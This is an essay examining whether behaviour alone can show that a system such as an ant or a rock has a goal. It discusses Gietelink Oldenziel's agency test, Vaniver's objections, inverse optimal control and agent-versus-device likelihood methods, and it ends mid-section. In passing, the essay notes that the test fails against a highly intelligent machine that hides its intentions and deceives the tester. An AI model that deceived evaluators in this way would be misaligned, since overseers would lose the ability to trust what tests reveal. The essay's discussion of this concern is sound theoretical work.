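# Can behaviour alone tell a rock from an ant? Action sets, complicated goals and tests of goal-directedness

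## The test, the rock and the ant

A behavioural test of goal-directedness is a way to judge whether a system has a goal using only what it does, including what it does when someone disturbs it. The system can be anything whose behaviour an observer can follow, such as a person, an ant, a thermostat or a rock. These tests matter because people attribute goals to things all the time, mostly without looking inside them. For example, an ant that crosses a table towards a grain of sugar seems to be after the sugar, while a rock that tumbles down a hillside doesn't seem to be after anything.

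Ants seek sugar and rocks fall, both dependably. A sceptic can argue that if the ant's movement is evidence of a goal (eating something sweet), the rock's movement should be evidence of one too (lowering its gravitational energy). Pointing out that ants are alive or have nervous systems doesn't answer this objection, because a behavioural test has to distinguish ants from rocks by what they do rather than by their make-up.

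Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel proposed a test of this kind, the Intentional Agency Experiment, on 10 July 2018, while attending a summer programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that works on the theory of AI safety. According to *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019), everyone there had one full day to write up ideas for the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site, and they produced 28 posts. Since he had only a day to write up the experiment, it is fairest to read it as a sketch. Gietelink Oldenziel was worried about a very intelligent machine that hides its intentions, but his test applies to anything. The most searching reply, from a commenter called Vaniver, was about a rock in a bowl.

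### Goals, options and interventions

In 1976 the philosopher Larry Wright gave a formula for goal-directed behaviour, which Trusted (1987) sets out in *Teleological Explanations*. A system does something for the sake of an outcome if and only if the behaviour tends to bring the outcome about and occurs *because* it tends to bring it about. A rock in a bowl meets the first condition, since rolling tends to take it to the bottom. It seems to fail the second. On the ordinary view, the rock rolls because of its weight and the slope, not because of where rolling leads.

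Nissen (2022), in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, denies that intentional human action has the structure Wright's formula describes, and concludes that Wright cannot extend that structure by metaphor from people to nonhuman behaviour, as he had wanted to. The formula works well enough for an ant that can get to the sugar, but it fits awkwardly when the goal is out of reach. An ant circling a sealed jar of sugar seems to be after the sugar, though nothing it does tends to get it any.

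Two more terms will come up constantly. A system's *policy* is the full rule that says what it would do in each situation, for instance "take the short path if it is clear, otherwise go round". An observer sees only those parts of a policy that the situations so far have called for. A system's *action set* contains the actions open to it in a situation, including those it never takes. (Its "options" are the same thing.)

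An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, rather than just observing its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives an example. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on a fifth of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days each probability is 0.1. Someone who only watches her will find that she gets a migraine on about 65% of the days she eats a banana. This is P(migraine | banana), the probability of a migraine given that she ate a banana. The bananas don't cause the migraines, though. If an experimenter makes her eat one regardless of her potassium level, the chance of a migraine is P(migraine | do(banana)), where "do" marks the intervention. It is 26%, the same as if the experimenter makes her go without.

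A test of goals needs the second kind of number. Suppose strong ants tend to choose a steep path and usually arrive. The success rate among ants seen on that path then reflects their strength as well as the path. To learn which path is best for a particular ant, a tester has to ask what would happen if that ant took each one.

### The intentional stance

People already have an informal method for dealing with things that have goals, which Dennett (1981) called the intentional stance in *True Believers*. Someone using it decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and then predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, which predicts from a thing's physical constitution and the laws of physics, and with the design stance, which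 predicts that a thing will do what it was designed to do. Using the design stance, most people can predict that their alarm clock will ring at the set time without knowing its physics.

The intentional stance works on people and on most mammals. Dennett extended it to fish, spiders and clams, and to a thermostat, which turns off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough. It also works a little on lightning. An electrician explained to him that lightning always wants the best way to ground, and that one can protect a water pump by giving the lightning a better path. Dennett calls any system an intentional system if the stance reliably predicts much of its behaviour, and his later summary, *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), adds "whatever its innards", so his criterion is behavioural.

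It also revives the sceptic's objection. Dennett raised the problem himself, using the lectern he was speaking from as his example. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and that desire would stay put, and the lectern does. Dennett rejected the case because the intentional stance gives no predictive power that the audience did not already have. Everyone knew the lectern would do nothing, and he had chosen the beliefs and desires to fit what it does. The rock is a slightly harder case because it moves to a particular place.

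### How the experiment works

Gietelink Oldenziel turned the last step of the stance, the prediction that an agent will do what best serves its goal, into a test that runs in rounds and has four parts.

W is a world in the form of a causal model, which is a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects, with no loops and with probabilities attached. R is the system under test, which he asks the reader to picture as a little robot. G is a candidate goal, which is for one of the variables to take a particular value, such as N₀ = 10. B is the list of R's possible actions, {a₁, …, aₙ}.

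One of these actions is best for G. It is the action a_best for which

P(G | do(a_best)) ≥ P(G | do(aᵢ)) for every action aᵢ on the list.

In the first round, the tester asks R to choose an action from B. If R chooses anything other than the best action, the test ends and the tester concludes that R does not have goal G. If R chooses the best action, the tester asks it to suppose that this action has no chance of achieving G, and to choose again. If R then picks the best of the remaining actions, the tester rules that one out too, and so on down the list. The more rounds R passes, the more agency it has. Gietelink Oldenziel imagined a continuum from a rock, through an ant that passes some of the tests, to humans and beyond.

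The later rounds matter because a first choice may be an accident or a fixed habit. A system that takes a path out of habit will keep taking it once it leads nowhere, whereas a system that takes it because of where it leads should switch. The later rounds are an attempt to test for Wright's second condition, the "because", by showing more of the policy than a single choice does.

The rule is harsh as it stands, because an ant that wants the sugar but doesn't know about the shortest path fails at once. Gietelink Oldenziel saw this and suggested letting R continue if its choice is close to the best, or giving it time to think. He conceded that the model doesn't work if R knows about the test and sets out to deceive the tester.

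### An ant with three routes

For example, an ant stands a short way from a drop of sugar water and can reach it along a twig, round a stone or across loose sand. Its chance of arriving within five minutes is 0.9 by the twig, 0.6 round the stone and 0.1 across the sand. G is "the ant reaches the sugar within five minutes" and B is {twig, stone, sand}.

The ant takes the twig and passes the first round, since 0.9 is the highest of the three numbers. The tester then makes the twig useless, leaving 0.6 and 0.1. The ant goes round the stone and passes again. The tester makes that route useless too, and the ant sets off across the sand. It passes this third round as well, but the result is uninformative because the sand was the only option left. A list of n actions allows at most n rounds, and at most n − 1 of them offer an alternative.

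An ant that picked at random among the remaining routes would get through all three rounds with probability 1/3 × 1/2 × 1, or one in six. A single clean run is therefore weak evidence, but two in a row would happen by luck only once in 36.

The rock sits on the side of a bowl, the tester lets go of it, and G is "the rock comes to rest at the bottom within a minute". Suppose the tester writes B = {roll}. Rolling achieves G with probability close to 1, and it is the best action because it is the only one listed. The rock rolls and passes, and no actions are left on the list.

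Suppose instead that the tester writes B = {roll, float}. Rolling still achieves G with probability 1, and floating in the air above the bowl achieves it with probability 0. The rock rolls, so this time it passes a round in which one of the listed actions was wrong. It fails the next round because rolling is ruled out and it should float, but it doesn't.

| System and list | Rounds passed | Rounds passed with an alternative | Chance that random picking does as well |
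|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, {twig, stone, sand} | 3 | 2 | 1/6 |
| Rock, {roll} | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rock, {roll, float} | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The rock did the same thing in the same bowl both times, but the tester's list of possible actions differed by one word. That word turned the first round from a formality into a success that random picking would achieve half the time. If the tester also listed "hover", "burrow" and "jump out", random picking would succeed one time in five. Gietelink Oldenziel himself held that a rock has no possible actions. His list would be empty, and the rock would score zero whatever it did.

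So B is an input that the tester supplies, and its length caps the score of whatever is being tested. If the ant is in a narrow glass tube with sugar at the far end and the tester writes B = {forward}, the ant can score no higher than the rock with B = {roll}. The ant could very likely also stop or turn round in the tube, but then it could have done so on the way to the twig too, and the list of three routes left those options out.

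### Telling things to a rock

Another difficulty is that the test in its pure form can't be run on a rock or an ant, so it can't distinguish them. From the second round on, the tester has to inform R that its last choice cannot succeed, and nobody can inform a rock of anything. Gietelink Oldenziel agreed, when Vaniver pressed him, that nobody can ask an ant to consider a hypothetical situation either, which only a human or a sophisticated robot can do.

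He proposes using an obstacle in place of the information. To find out whether an ant is seeking sugar or just wandering, an observer can check whether it heads for the sugar, then block its route and see whether it finds a way round. He thought people might test for agency this way in real life, which seems right for ants.

But an obstacle is a rough translation of "this action cannot succeed". Suppose the tester lays a barrier across the twig and the ant climbs over it and reaches the sugar. On a naive reading, the ant fails the test because it repeated a choice the tester had ruled out, which is absurd. Gietelink Oldenziel's answer was that the barrier hadn't ruled out the twig, which still had a fair chance of success. A clean version would need an omnipotent being who lets the ant go along the twig and stops it from reaching the sugar at the last possible moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia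 of Philosophy reports a relevant distinction made by Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of this formalism. Claims with "do" concern interventions that someone actually performs, while counterfactuals concern hypothetical ones. The information in the later rounds is hypothetical, but a barrier is a real object that changes the ant's surroundings in other ways besides lowering the odds.

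The test translates even less well to the rock. A board across the side of the bowl will stop the rock, which will then rest against it. One tester might record that the rock learned that rolling was useless and failed to switch, while another might record that the board held it up. Nothing in the experiment favours the first description over the second, but the test can't be scored without the first.

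### Vaniver's objection

Vaniver asked how the experiment separates the rock from the ant at all, and the objection has two halves.

One half concerns the goal. Wherever in the bowl the rock starts, it behaves as though it wanted to follow a particular path to the bottom. An observer can rule out some simple goals. A rock that wanted to reach the bottom as quickly as possible and stay there would not overshoot and roll up the other side, as rocks in bowls do. But the goal "follow this path, overshoot included" fits perfectly, and Vaniver saw no good reason to penalise the rock for having a complicated goal, since people have very complicated ones too. Any behaviour fits some goal if the goal can be as detailed as one likes. We can call this the *problem of complicated goals*.

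The list B is the subject of the other half. Vaniver suspected that the experiment denies the rock agency because of the size of its action set, and objected that the procedure does not establish what that set is. It establishes only which actions a system takes and whether they match rational choice for a given goal. A rock that could either float or roll, and rolls, would leave the same record as a rock that can only roll. The *action-set problem* is that behaviour does not show what else a system could have done.

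Either problem alone undermines the test, because the tester chooses both the goal G and the action set B before the test begins. Since goals can be complicated, the tester can always choose a G that fits the behaviour. If the tester chooses the wrong B, no amount of watching will correct it. Dennett's complaint that he had tailored the lectern's desires to fit applies only to the first problem, because his stance predicts what a system will do and the lectern's unused options play no part in that prediction.

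Vaniver also suggested that people really settle the matter by using what they know about physics and machinery. They look at a rock, see no actuators (parts such as legs or motors, through which a system can change its surroundings or its own motion) that would let it float, and infer that floating was never an option. Or they treat some matter as a passive baseline that just does what physics has it do, and call other matter active because it behaves so differently, even though the same physical laws govern both. Vaniver did not offer this as a solution, and warned that it gets "quite troublesome if you look at it too hard". Still, if it is even roughly right, the behavioural test gets its verdict on the rock from inspecting the rock.

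### The defence from idealisation

Gietelink Oldenziel replied that the experiment is an idealisation, a simple model of what intention is supposed to be. Applying any such model to the world takes approximations, practical knowledge and assumptions from outside the theory. Economists reason about what happens with all else equal, although this never holds in practice, and Galileo's results were valuable even though they ignored air resistance. By the model's definition, a system that passes over the best action for G does not have goal G. G Gordon Worley, a commenter, suspected that some impossibility result stood in the way. Gietelink Oldenziel answered that people do manage to recognise agency in the real world. He added that talk of actions makes sense only in a suitably coarse-grained description, one that leaves out physical detail.

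Much of this is fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates the general point with a small wooden car in a wind tunnel, which matches the real car's shape but not its material. People don't count that difference against the wind tunnel test. Likewise, the forgetfulness of real ants and the leaks in real barriers are not serious problems for the experiment.

The wooden car matches a real car in the respect that the engineers are testing. We can't assume the same of the experiment, because it measures agency by choices among options that the tester made up. A physicist who leaves air resistance out of her model of a pendulum knows roughly how large the error is, and she can add it back and see her prediction improve. A tester who wonders whether "float" belongs on the rock's list of options can't find out by watching the rock roll a thousand times. Making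 the model more realistic in other ways, such as adding time to think or a tolerance for near misses, doesn't help, because each refinement starts from a list that someone has already written.

The remark that people can tell agents from other things is true, and few people would hesitate over a rock and an ant. But this supports a behavioural test only if people judge by behaviour, and on Vaniver's account they check whether the thing has legs before they consider its behaviour.

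## Why a rock's path can always be read as pursuit of a goal

Vaniver's comments on *The Intentional Agency Experiment* have already given reason to reject one simple goal for the rock, reaching the bottom as fast as possible and staying there. A behavioural test should be able to rule out goals in this way. But the sceptic needs only one goal that fits the motion, and for at least one kind of rock, a short, natural-sounding goal fits it perfectly.

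### A rock in syrup

Suppose thick syrup fills the bowl, so that friction dominates the rock's motion. The rock no longer overshoots. It creeps towards the bottom, moving more and more slowly as the slope flattens out. If x is its distance from the lowest point and v is its velocity, then

v = −kx,

where k is a constant that is larger in a steeper bowl and smaller in thicker syrup. The minus sign means that the rock moves towards the bottom. Take k = 0.5 per second and a start 10 cm out. The rock sets off at 5 cm per second, and after two seconds it has 3.7 cm left to go and has slowed to 1.8 cm per second. It never quite arrives, so it is clearly not in a hurry.

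Now suppose the rock's goal is to minimise the total, over all time, of the penalty v² + k²x². The first term penalises speed. The second penalises distance from the bottom, and therefore height, because near the bottom of a rounded bowl height grows with the square of distance.

The actual motion turns out to be the best possible way to pursue this goal. To see why, rewrite the penalty:

v² + k²x² = (v + kx)² − 2kxv.

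Since v is the rate at which x changes, 2xv is the rate at which x² changes. Adding up the last term from the starting distance x₀ all the way to the bottom therefore gives exactly kx₀², and

total penalty = kx₀² + ∫(v + kx)² dt.

The first part depends only on the starting point, so it is the same for every path. The second part is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if v = −kx the whole way down. (Paths that don't approach the bottom have an infinite penalty, so we can ignore them.) The rock's motion is therefore the single best path, with a total penalty of k times the starting distance squared. With the numbers above, that is 0.5 × 10² = 50.

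| Way down from 10 cm | Penalty for speed | Penalty for distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rock's own motion | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| The same pattern, twice as fast | 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| The same pattern, half as fast | 12.5 | 50 | 62.5 |
| A steady 5 cm per second, then a dead stop | 50 | 16.7 | 66.7 |
| Staying put | 0 | 25 every second | unlimited |

An observer who saw only this table might well conclude that the rock was sensibly balancing speed against comfort. The goal has two terms and works from any starting point, so it isn't tailored to one path.

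However, the algebra also shows how easy the goal is to construct. Apart from a constant, the total penalty is ∫(v + kx)² dt, which penalises any departure from v = −kx. So "be low, but don't rush" and "move exactly as gravity and syrup make you move" rank every possible path in the same order. They are the same preference, although only the first sounds like a desire. A rock that overshoots needs a longer formula, because its motion depends on its speed as well as its position, but we can still write down the law it follows and penalise any departure from it.

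The rock's total of 50 in the table is impressive only compared with the 62.5 and the 66.7, and that comparison assumes the rock could have done what those rows describe. If gravity and syrup left it only one way down, 50 is both the lowest and the highest possible total, so the rock would be equally good at pursuing the opposite goal of making the penalty as large as possible. This connects Vaniver's two objections, because a goal's fit means something only if the rock had other options.

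### Working backwards from behaviour to cost

Control engineers call this *inverse optimal control*, because they normally start with a cost and look for the controller that minimises it. *The Inverse Problem of the Optimal Regulator* (Yokoyama, 1969) includes the example of a room that should stay at 20°C while people open and shut doors and the weather changes. The solution is a feedback law, a rule that sets the heating from the room's current state, however it got there. The rock's v = −kx has the same form, since the rock's velocity depends only on its current position.

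In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started from an optimal policy and the constraints of the problem, and looked for the cost functions that lead to that policy. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear System Optimal?*, examined when a given controller is optimal for some cost. The rock in syrup is about the simplest case of this.

The answer to Kalman's question is sometimes no. One reason Yokoyama gives for studying the inverse problem is that it separates control laws that are optimal in some sense from those that aren't. It can do this because engineers restrict the cost functions they will consider. Suppose we allow only penalties of the form v² + qx², where q isn't negative. Then a rock that creeps down at any rate c, so that v = −cx, is optimal for the goal with q = c². But a rock that moved away from the bottom, speeding up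 as it got further out, wouldn't be optimal for any of these goals. Behaviour can therefore rule out every goal in a restricted set. The problem of complicated goals arises because the sceptic doesn't accept any such restriction.

Engineers also know which actions are available to the system they control. Yokoyama's ingredients for an optimal control problem are a model of cause and effect, the starting and finishing conditions, a measure of performance and the "permitted methods" for doing the task, which are an action set. An engineer who steers a rocket back to its planned path knows which thrusts the rocket can produce, so she can say how much worse the alternatives would have performed. Someone who works backwards from a rolling rock has to make up the action set.

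Physicists describe the motion of lifeless things in a similar way, using the *principle of least action*. The action of a path is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over time. Of all the paths between two given points in a given time, an object takes one where small changes to the path leave the action unchanged to a first approximation. Over short enough stretches, this path has the lowest action. (For a frictionless rock in a bowl, "short enough" means less than half of a full back-and-forth swing.) For example, a rock tossed straight up and caught at the same height one second later peaks at about 1.2 metres, because the action is lowest for that arc. A higher arc in the same second would add potential energy, which lowers the action, but it would also need more speed, which would raise the action by more.

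We could also read minimising action as a goal, but it would be a strange one. Potential energy enters the action with a minus sign, so a rock with this goal would prefer to move slowly and be high up, whereas we read the rock in syrup as wanting to be low. If both readings were correct, draining the syrup from the bowl would reverse the rock's preference about height. It seems much more likely that these preferences belong to the mathematics we chose for each case. The principle also takes the end point as given. It determines how the rock gets there in one second, but not where the rock is trying to go, which is what a test of goals should find out.

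### A theorem for every deterministic policy

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, proved that the rock in syrup is not a special case.

The argument applies to any system that takes in a sensor value and puts out an action at each step, with a finite list of each. A theorist studying the system from outside knows its whole policy, which puts her in a far better position than any real tester. She looks for an environment and a goal that would make sense of that policy. The environment includes a "success" signal that the system can't see, and the goal is to make success happen at least once. The environment needn't resemble the system's real surroundings, because it represents what the system supposedly believes about the world and what it supposedly wants.

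A policy is deterministic if it never leaves the next action to chance. McGregor and colleagues show that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some environment and goal, meaning that every other policy does worse.

The proof in the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), constructs an environment that sends the system random sensor values. At each step, success occurs with probability 3/4 as long as the system has done exactly what the policy prescribes so far. After a single deviation, the system enters the paper's "doom" environment, in which success never occurs.

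A system that follows the policy forever will succeed at some point with probability 1, because the chance of missing n times in a row is (1/4)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows. A system that deviates at the first step gets only one chance, so it succeeds with probability 3/4. One that first deviates at the second step gets two chances and succeeds with probability 15/16. Deviating later brings the probability closer to 1, but it always stays below 1. The sensor values are random so that every situation has some chance of coming up. A deviation in any situation, however rare, therefore lowers the probability of success below 1.

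For a rock, the sensor values could be the places where someone sets it down, and the actions could be "roll left", "roll right", "stay" and "float". By the theorem, the rock can then be described as an agent that believes it must roll exactly as rocks do or permanently lose any chance of success. Dennett's lectern example makes the same point without a proof.

The second half of the theorem is that only deterministic policies can be uniquely optimal. A policy that involves chance is a mixture of other policies, so its probability of success is an average of theirs, and at least one of them must do as well as the average. Suppose an ant picks at random between two equally good routes to the sugar. Its policy isn't uniquely optimal for any environment and goal, while the rock's policy is uniquely optimal for some. Anyone who took unique optimality as the mark of a goal would have to call the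 rock more goal-directed than the ant.

Whether a policy is optimal depends on which other policies it is compared with. McGregor and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the well-known absent-minded driver puzzle. A driver on a motorway with endless identical exits wants to take the second one, but he has no memory, so he can't tell whether he has already passed any. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 1/2, where it is 1/4. Tossing a coin at each exit is therefore the only optimal policy among drivers without memory, but it is a poor one if we include drivers who can remember one exit, since they succeed every time.

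If only one action is possible, there is only one policy, and McGregor and colleagues note that this policy is uniquely optimal in every environment. So if a rock can only roll, rolling is optimal for every goal, whether the goal is to reach the rim or the moon.

McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". Every deterministic policy is optimal for some goal, so systems that are optimal for some goal need not share any special behaviour that a test could look for. The theorem also weakens a natural defence of the Intentional Agency Experiment, which is that its later rounds reveal more of the policy. The theorem applies even to a theorist who already knows the whole policy.

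"In a sense" is the right qualification, because the authors describe the theorem as a challenge for anyone who wants to detect agents by their behaviour, which is weaker than a proof that nobody can. They think their framework crucially lacks Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others. The framework determines which beliefs and goals are *consistent* with a policy, but not which are better or more natural. They doubt that it would ever be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by its belief that it must do exactly what it does. They suspect that the missing piece has to do with limits on memory and other resources, which they say they have only begun to study.

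### Goals about whole histories

Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, made a similar argument in December 2018. He was responding to the idea that a very capable AI system must pursue goals because rational agents maximise expected utility, which means they score each outcome and choose the action with the best average score. As Grace (2021) reconstructs his argument, any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, suppose a creature lies on the ground and twitches. We can define a utility function that takes the entire history of the world so far and returns 1 if the creature then does whatever it in fact does after that history, and 0 otherwise. The creature gets a perfect score, and a rock would too if we defined a function for it in the same way.

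The construction can fail if the creature collects a point for every correct twitch, because it might do better to skip one twitch, save its life and collect thousands more points later. To prevent this, the creature must also lose all later points if it makes a wrong move, which makes the penalty much like the doom environment.

It matters that these goals are about histories, not just places. Grace gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. If she cared only about where she is, she would have paid twice to end up where she started, but she may have wanted a trip to Paris, in which case her choices make sense. Similarly, a rock without syrup rolls through the bottom, climbs the far side and comes back. If we score only places, it seems to prefer the side to the bottom and then the bottom to the side, though this conflict arises only if the rock could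 have stopped at the bottom on its way through. Scoring histories removes the conflict, because we can say the rock wanted to swing. With goals this flexible, one could even say that a motionless rock wants to convince onlookers that it is a rock.

Grace objects that a system can look coherent from outside without being coherent inside. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars stay parked, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the disagreement. So a car's behaviour can fit the goal of staying parked even if nobody in it has that goal.

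This is a good reason to distrust goals that merely fit, but a behavioural test can't use it, because it requires looking inside the car. Looking inside doesn't settle everything either. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether a machine's internal states change as a rational agent's beliefs should when new information comes in. (A POMDP is a standard model of choosing actions when one can't fully see the state of the world.) They found that even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation on which its internal state influences the world, though its "actions" exist only in that interpretation. So a consistent interpretation of a machine's internal states doesn't show that the machine can do anything, let alone that it could have done something else.

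A more direct reply to Shah's argument is that goals of this kind are useless for prediction. Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's logic but objected that "it maximises the function that rewards whatever it does" is a bad theory of a twitching robot, just as "the witch down the street did it" is a bad theory of anything. We could not work out the robot's next twitch from its goal without already knowing what that twitch would be.

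Shah largely agrees. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, he holds that when we say an agent is pursuing a goal, we are predicting what it will do in new circumstances. He compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One searches for the best move, and the other looks up its moves in a giant table. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row *loses*. The searching program adapts, while the table program keeps making its old moves and loses to almost anyone. We could say that the second program's goal is to follow its table, but Shah calls that a "weird complicated goal" that perhaps shouldn't count. He says he doesn't know, in theory, how to separate the goals that should count from the rest.

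*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot that finds things that look blue and shoots them with a laser. An observer can say its goal is to minimise blue, then add an exception for holograms when its behaviour around them doesn't fit. The essay compares this to overfitting a curve, where someone adds bends until the line passes through every point but learns nothing about where the next point will fall.

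These replies seem right about the twitching creature, the lookup table and the rock that fears doom, but they don't work for the rock in syrup. Its goal has two terms and one constant, and it does predict new cases. If we set the rock down 20 cm out instead of 10, we can work out from the goal that it will start at 10 cm per second and accumulate a total penalty of 200. But v = −kx gives the same motion with less calculation. To reject the goal, a tester has to compare it with a mechanical description of the same rock, perhaps by penalising whichever is more complicated.

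## Weighing a goal against a mechanical description

The obvious way to compare them is by length. We credit a system with a goal only if the goal describes its behaviour more briefly than a mechanical account does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates this with Dennett's example of a falling stone. If we say that the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola and not some other path, whereas Newton's laws explain both the parabola and the landing.

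We could repair the goal by making it more specific. Perhaps the stone wants to reach the ground while keeping its sideways speed and accelerating downwards at 9.8 metres per second squared. This goal fits the motion, but it now contains the mechanical description. Similarly, the goal of the rock in syrup is essentially to obey v = −kx. The general proof that every deterministic policy suits some goal also works by writing the whole policy into the beliefs and goal it ascribes to the system. An explanation of this kind can't be shorter than a description of the behaviour, because it includes one.

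Vaniver thought that we surely shouldn't penalise the rock for having a complicated goal. Comparing the length of a goal's description with that of a mechanical description doesn't do that, at least not directly. A person may have many goals, such as finishing a degree and getting home before the rain, but a mechanical description of their brain and muscles would be vastly longer than a list of those goals. The rock does badly in the comparison because its mechanical description is so short.

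A short description alone would be a poor criterion for goal-directedness. *Goals and short descriptions* contrasts goal-directed policies with lookup tables that list an action for every observation. Most such tables have no shorter description, whereas we can describe a trained policy by giving the training algorithm and the reward. But the essay also includes the caveat that we can describe any policy this way if we construct a suitable reward. And the rock's policy, "always roll", is about as short as a policy can be, so by this criterion the rock would be more goal-directed than the ant.

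The comparison may reflect more than what people find convenient. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's exact finger movements as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, without ever thinking of him as wanting anything. He argues that they would still miss something real, because countless other finger movements, or another broker's, would have had the same effect on the market. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, asks why we shouldn't always prefer chemical explanations, whose principles are wider, deeper and more precise. He answers with a "unity condition": an explanation by goals is justified when it unifies behaviour that no single mechanism unifies. The rock fails this condition, since one law of motion covers every descent. An ant that climbs twigs, rounds stones and crosses sand to get to sugar is more likely to meet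 it, unless one simple mechanism produces all three behaviours.

### Devices and agents on a grid

Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a calculation. They ask how probable the observed moves would be if the system were a *device*, which responds mechanically to its inputs, and how probable they would be if it were an *agent*, which acts to achieve a goal. Since they don't know which device or which goal, they average over many of each, with weights that they fix in advance. Each average is called a mixture. They then start from even odds and apply Bayes' rule:

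P(agent | moves) = M_agents / (M_agents + M_devices),

where M_agents is the probability of the moves under the mixture of agents, and M_devices is their probability under the mixture of devices.

They tried this on a triangle in a small maze with four coloured balloons. The triangle can move up, down, left or right. The experimenter steers it, so the kind of behaviour in each run is known.

A device chooses its move based on its last move and what is in the cell ahead (a wall, nothing, or one of the balloons), which makes 24 possible situations. The first time the triangle is in a given situation, each move has probability 1/4. If it makes the same move there every time, the probability of that move rises to 2/5 on the second visit and 1/2 on the third, so consistent reactions soon become easy to predict.

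An agent that wants one of the four balloons makes a mistake some fraction of the time and otherwise makes a best move towards that balloon. The calculation averages over every error rate from 0 to 1. This allows for more error than the Intentional Agency Experiment, where one wrong choice in the first round ends the test.

The scores below are negative log likelihoods, meaning minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the moves. Lower scores are better, and each extra point means the moves are about 2.7 times less probable.

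| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

These results mostly match what people would say. The direct route to the balloon favours an agent by 6.85 points, or odds of about 940 to 1. Even the triangle that took nearly twice as many steps as necessary counts as an agent.

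Pure guessing, which gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4, scores 1.39 points per step, or 34.7 points for the 25 steps of circling. The agent score of 37.48 is worse than that, so the four goals did not help predict the circles. For the random moves, guessing scores 138.6 points, which is better than both descriptions. Bayes' rule still gives a 92% probability that the random mover is a device, because the calculation allows only two options, agent and device. A result of "device" can therefore mean that the mechanical description is good, or only that it is slightly less bad than the agent description.

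The error rate also accounts only for random mistakes. An average chess player facing a grandmaster is clearly trying to win, but will make the same kinds of mistake repeatedly. Someone who treats these mistakes as random noise on top of perfect play will misunderstand the player.

### An ant that follows simple rules

Suppose an ant walks towards the stronger smell of sugar and, when something blocks its way, turns and follows the edge. The wall-following triangle is a reasonable model of how the ant handles obstacles. Orseau and colleagues remark that the triangle's behaviour seems to lose its agency once we have the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn", though one might be tempted to say that the triangle wants to avoid walls.

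By this method, the ant is probably a device, like the rock. Reacting without planning doesn't by itself make something a device. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. The network plays well even without searching ahead, and "it wants to win at go" is a much shorter description of it than the mechanical one, which is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it's too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

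So the verdict on the ant depends on how many rules it takes to describe its behaviour. An ant that needs only three rules counts as a device, while one that needs thousands may well count as an agent, even though both reach the sugar. A defender of the method could accept this and hold that the three-rule ant has no goal. That position is reasonable, but it gives up on the original task of telling a rock from an ant, because it puts simple ants in the same category as the rock.

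### What the tester still has to supply

The only goals in the maze experiment were the four balloons. If the tester had also included "stay next to a wall" and "keep going round this loop", the agent scores for those two paths could have been much better.

In one of Orseau and colleagues' runs, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to another. The device score is 64.49. If each agent has to keep the same goal throughout, the agent score is 92.14 and the triangle counts as a device. If agents may switch goals, the agent score falls to 30.30 and the triangle counts as an agent by a huge margin. Letting agents switch goals is sensible, since people and animals do change course. But the triangle made the same moves in both calculations, so the reversal came entirely from the tester's assumptions about goals.

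The later measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) has the same kind of input. It is defined with respect to a known goal or a set of candidate goals, so someone still has to decide which goals to consider.

The method also has trouble with very small decisions, because they leave nothing to compress. Take the rock with the action set {roll, float}, and suppose the candidate goals are "be at the bottom" and "be in the air". Someone sets the rock down on the side of the bowl ten times, and it rolls every time. With two possible actions, the device mixture gives this a probability of

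1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 10/11 = 1/11.

An agent that wants to be at the bottom, and makes mistakes at an unknown rate ε, rolls ten times with probability (1 − ε)¹⁰. Averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1, this probability is also 1/11. The goal of being in the air gives 1/11 too, because the possible error rates include 100%, and a rock that wanted to be in the air but always made the wrong move would roll every time.

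The method therefore gives even odds that the rock is an agent. The odds stay even after a thousand rolls, or after any combination of rolls and floats, because "it rolls at a certain rate" and "it makes mistakes at a certain rate" are the same description in different words. They would also stay even for an ant that repeatedly chose between two paths while nothing else about its situation changed. If we decide that rolling is the rock's only possible action, both descriptions predict it with certainty, so watching the rock still gives no evidence either way.

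### Allowing every possible goal

We could try to avoid choosing a list of goals by including all of them and giving shorter ones more weight. The standard way to do this is a *universal prior*, which covers every computer program and halves the weight for each extra bit of length. The same kind of prior can cover all devices.

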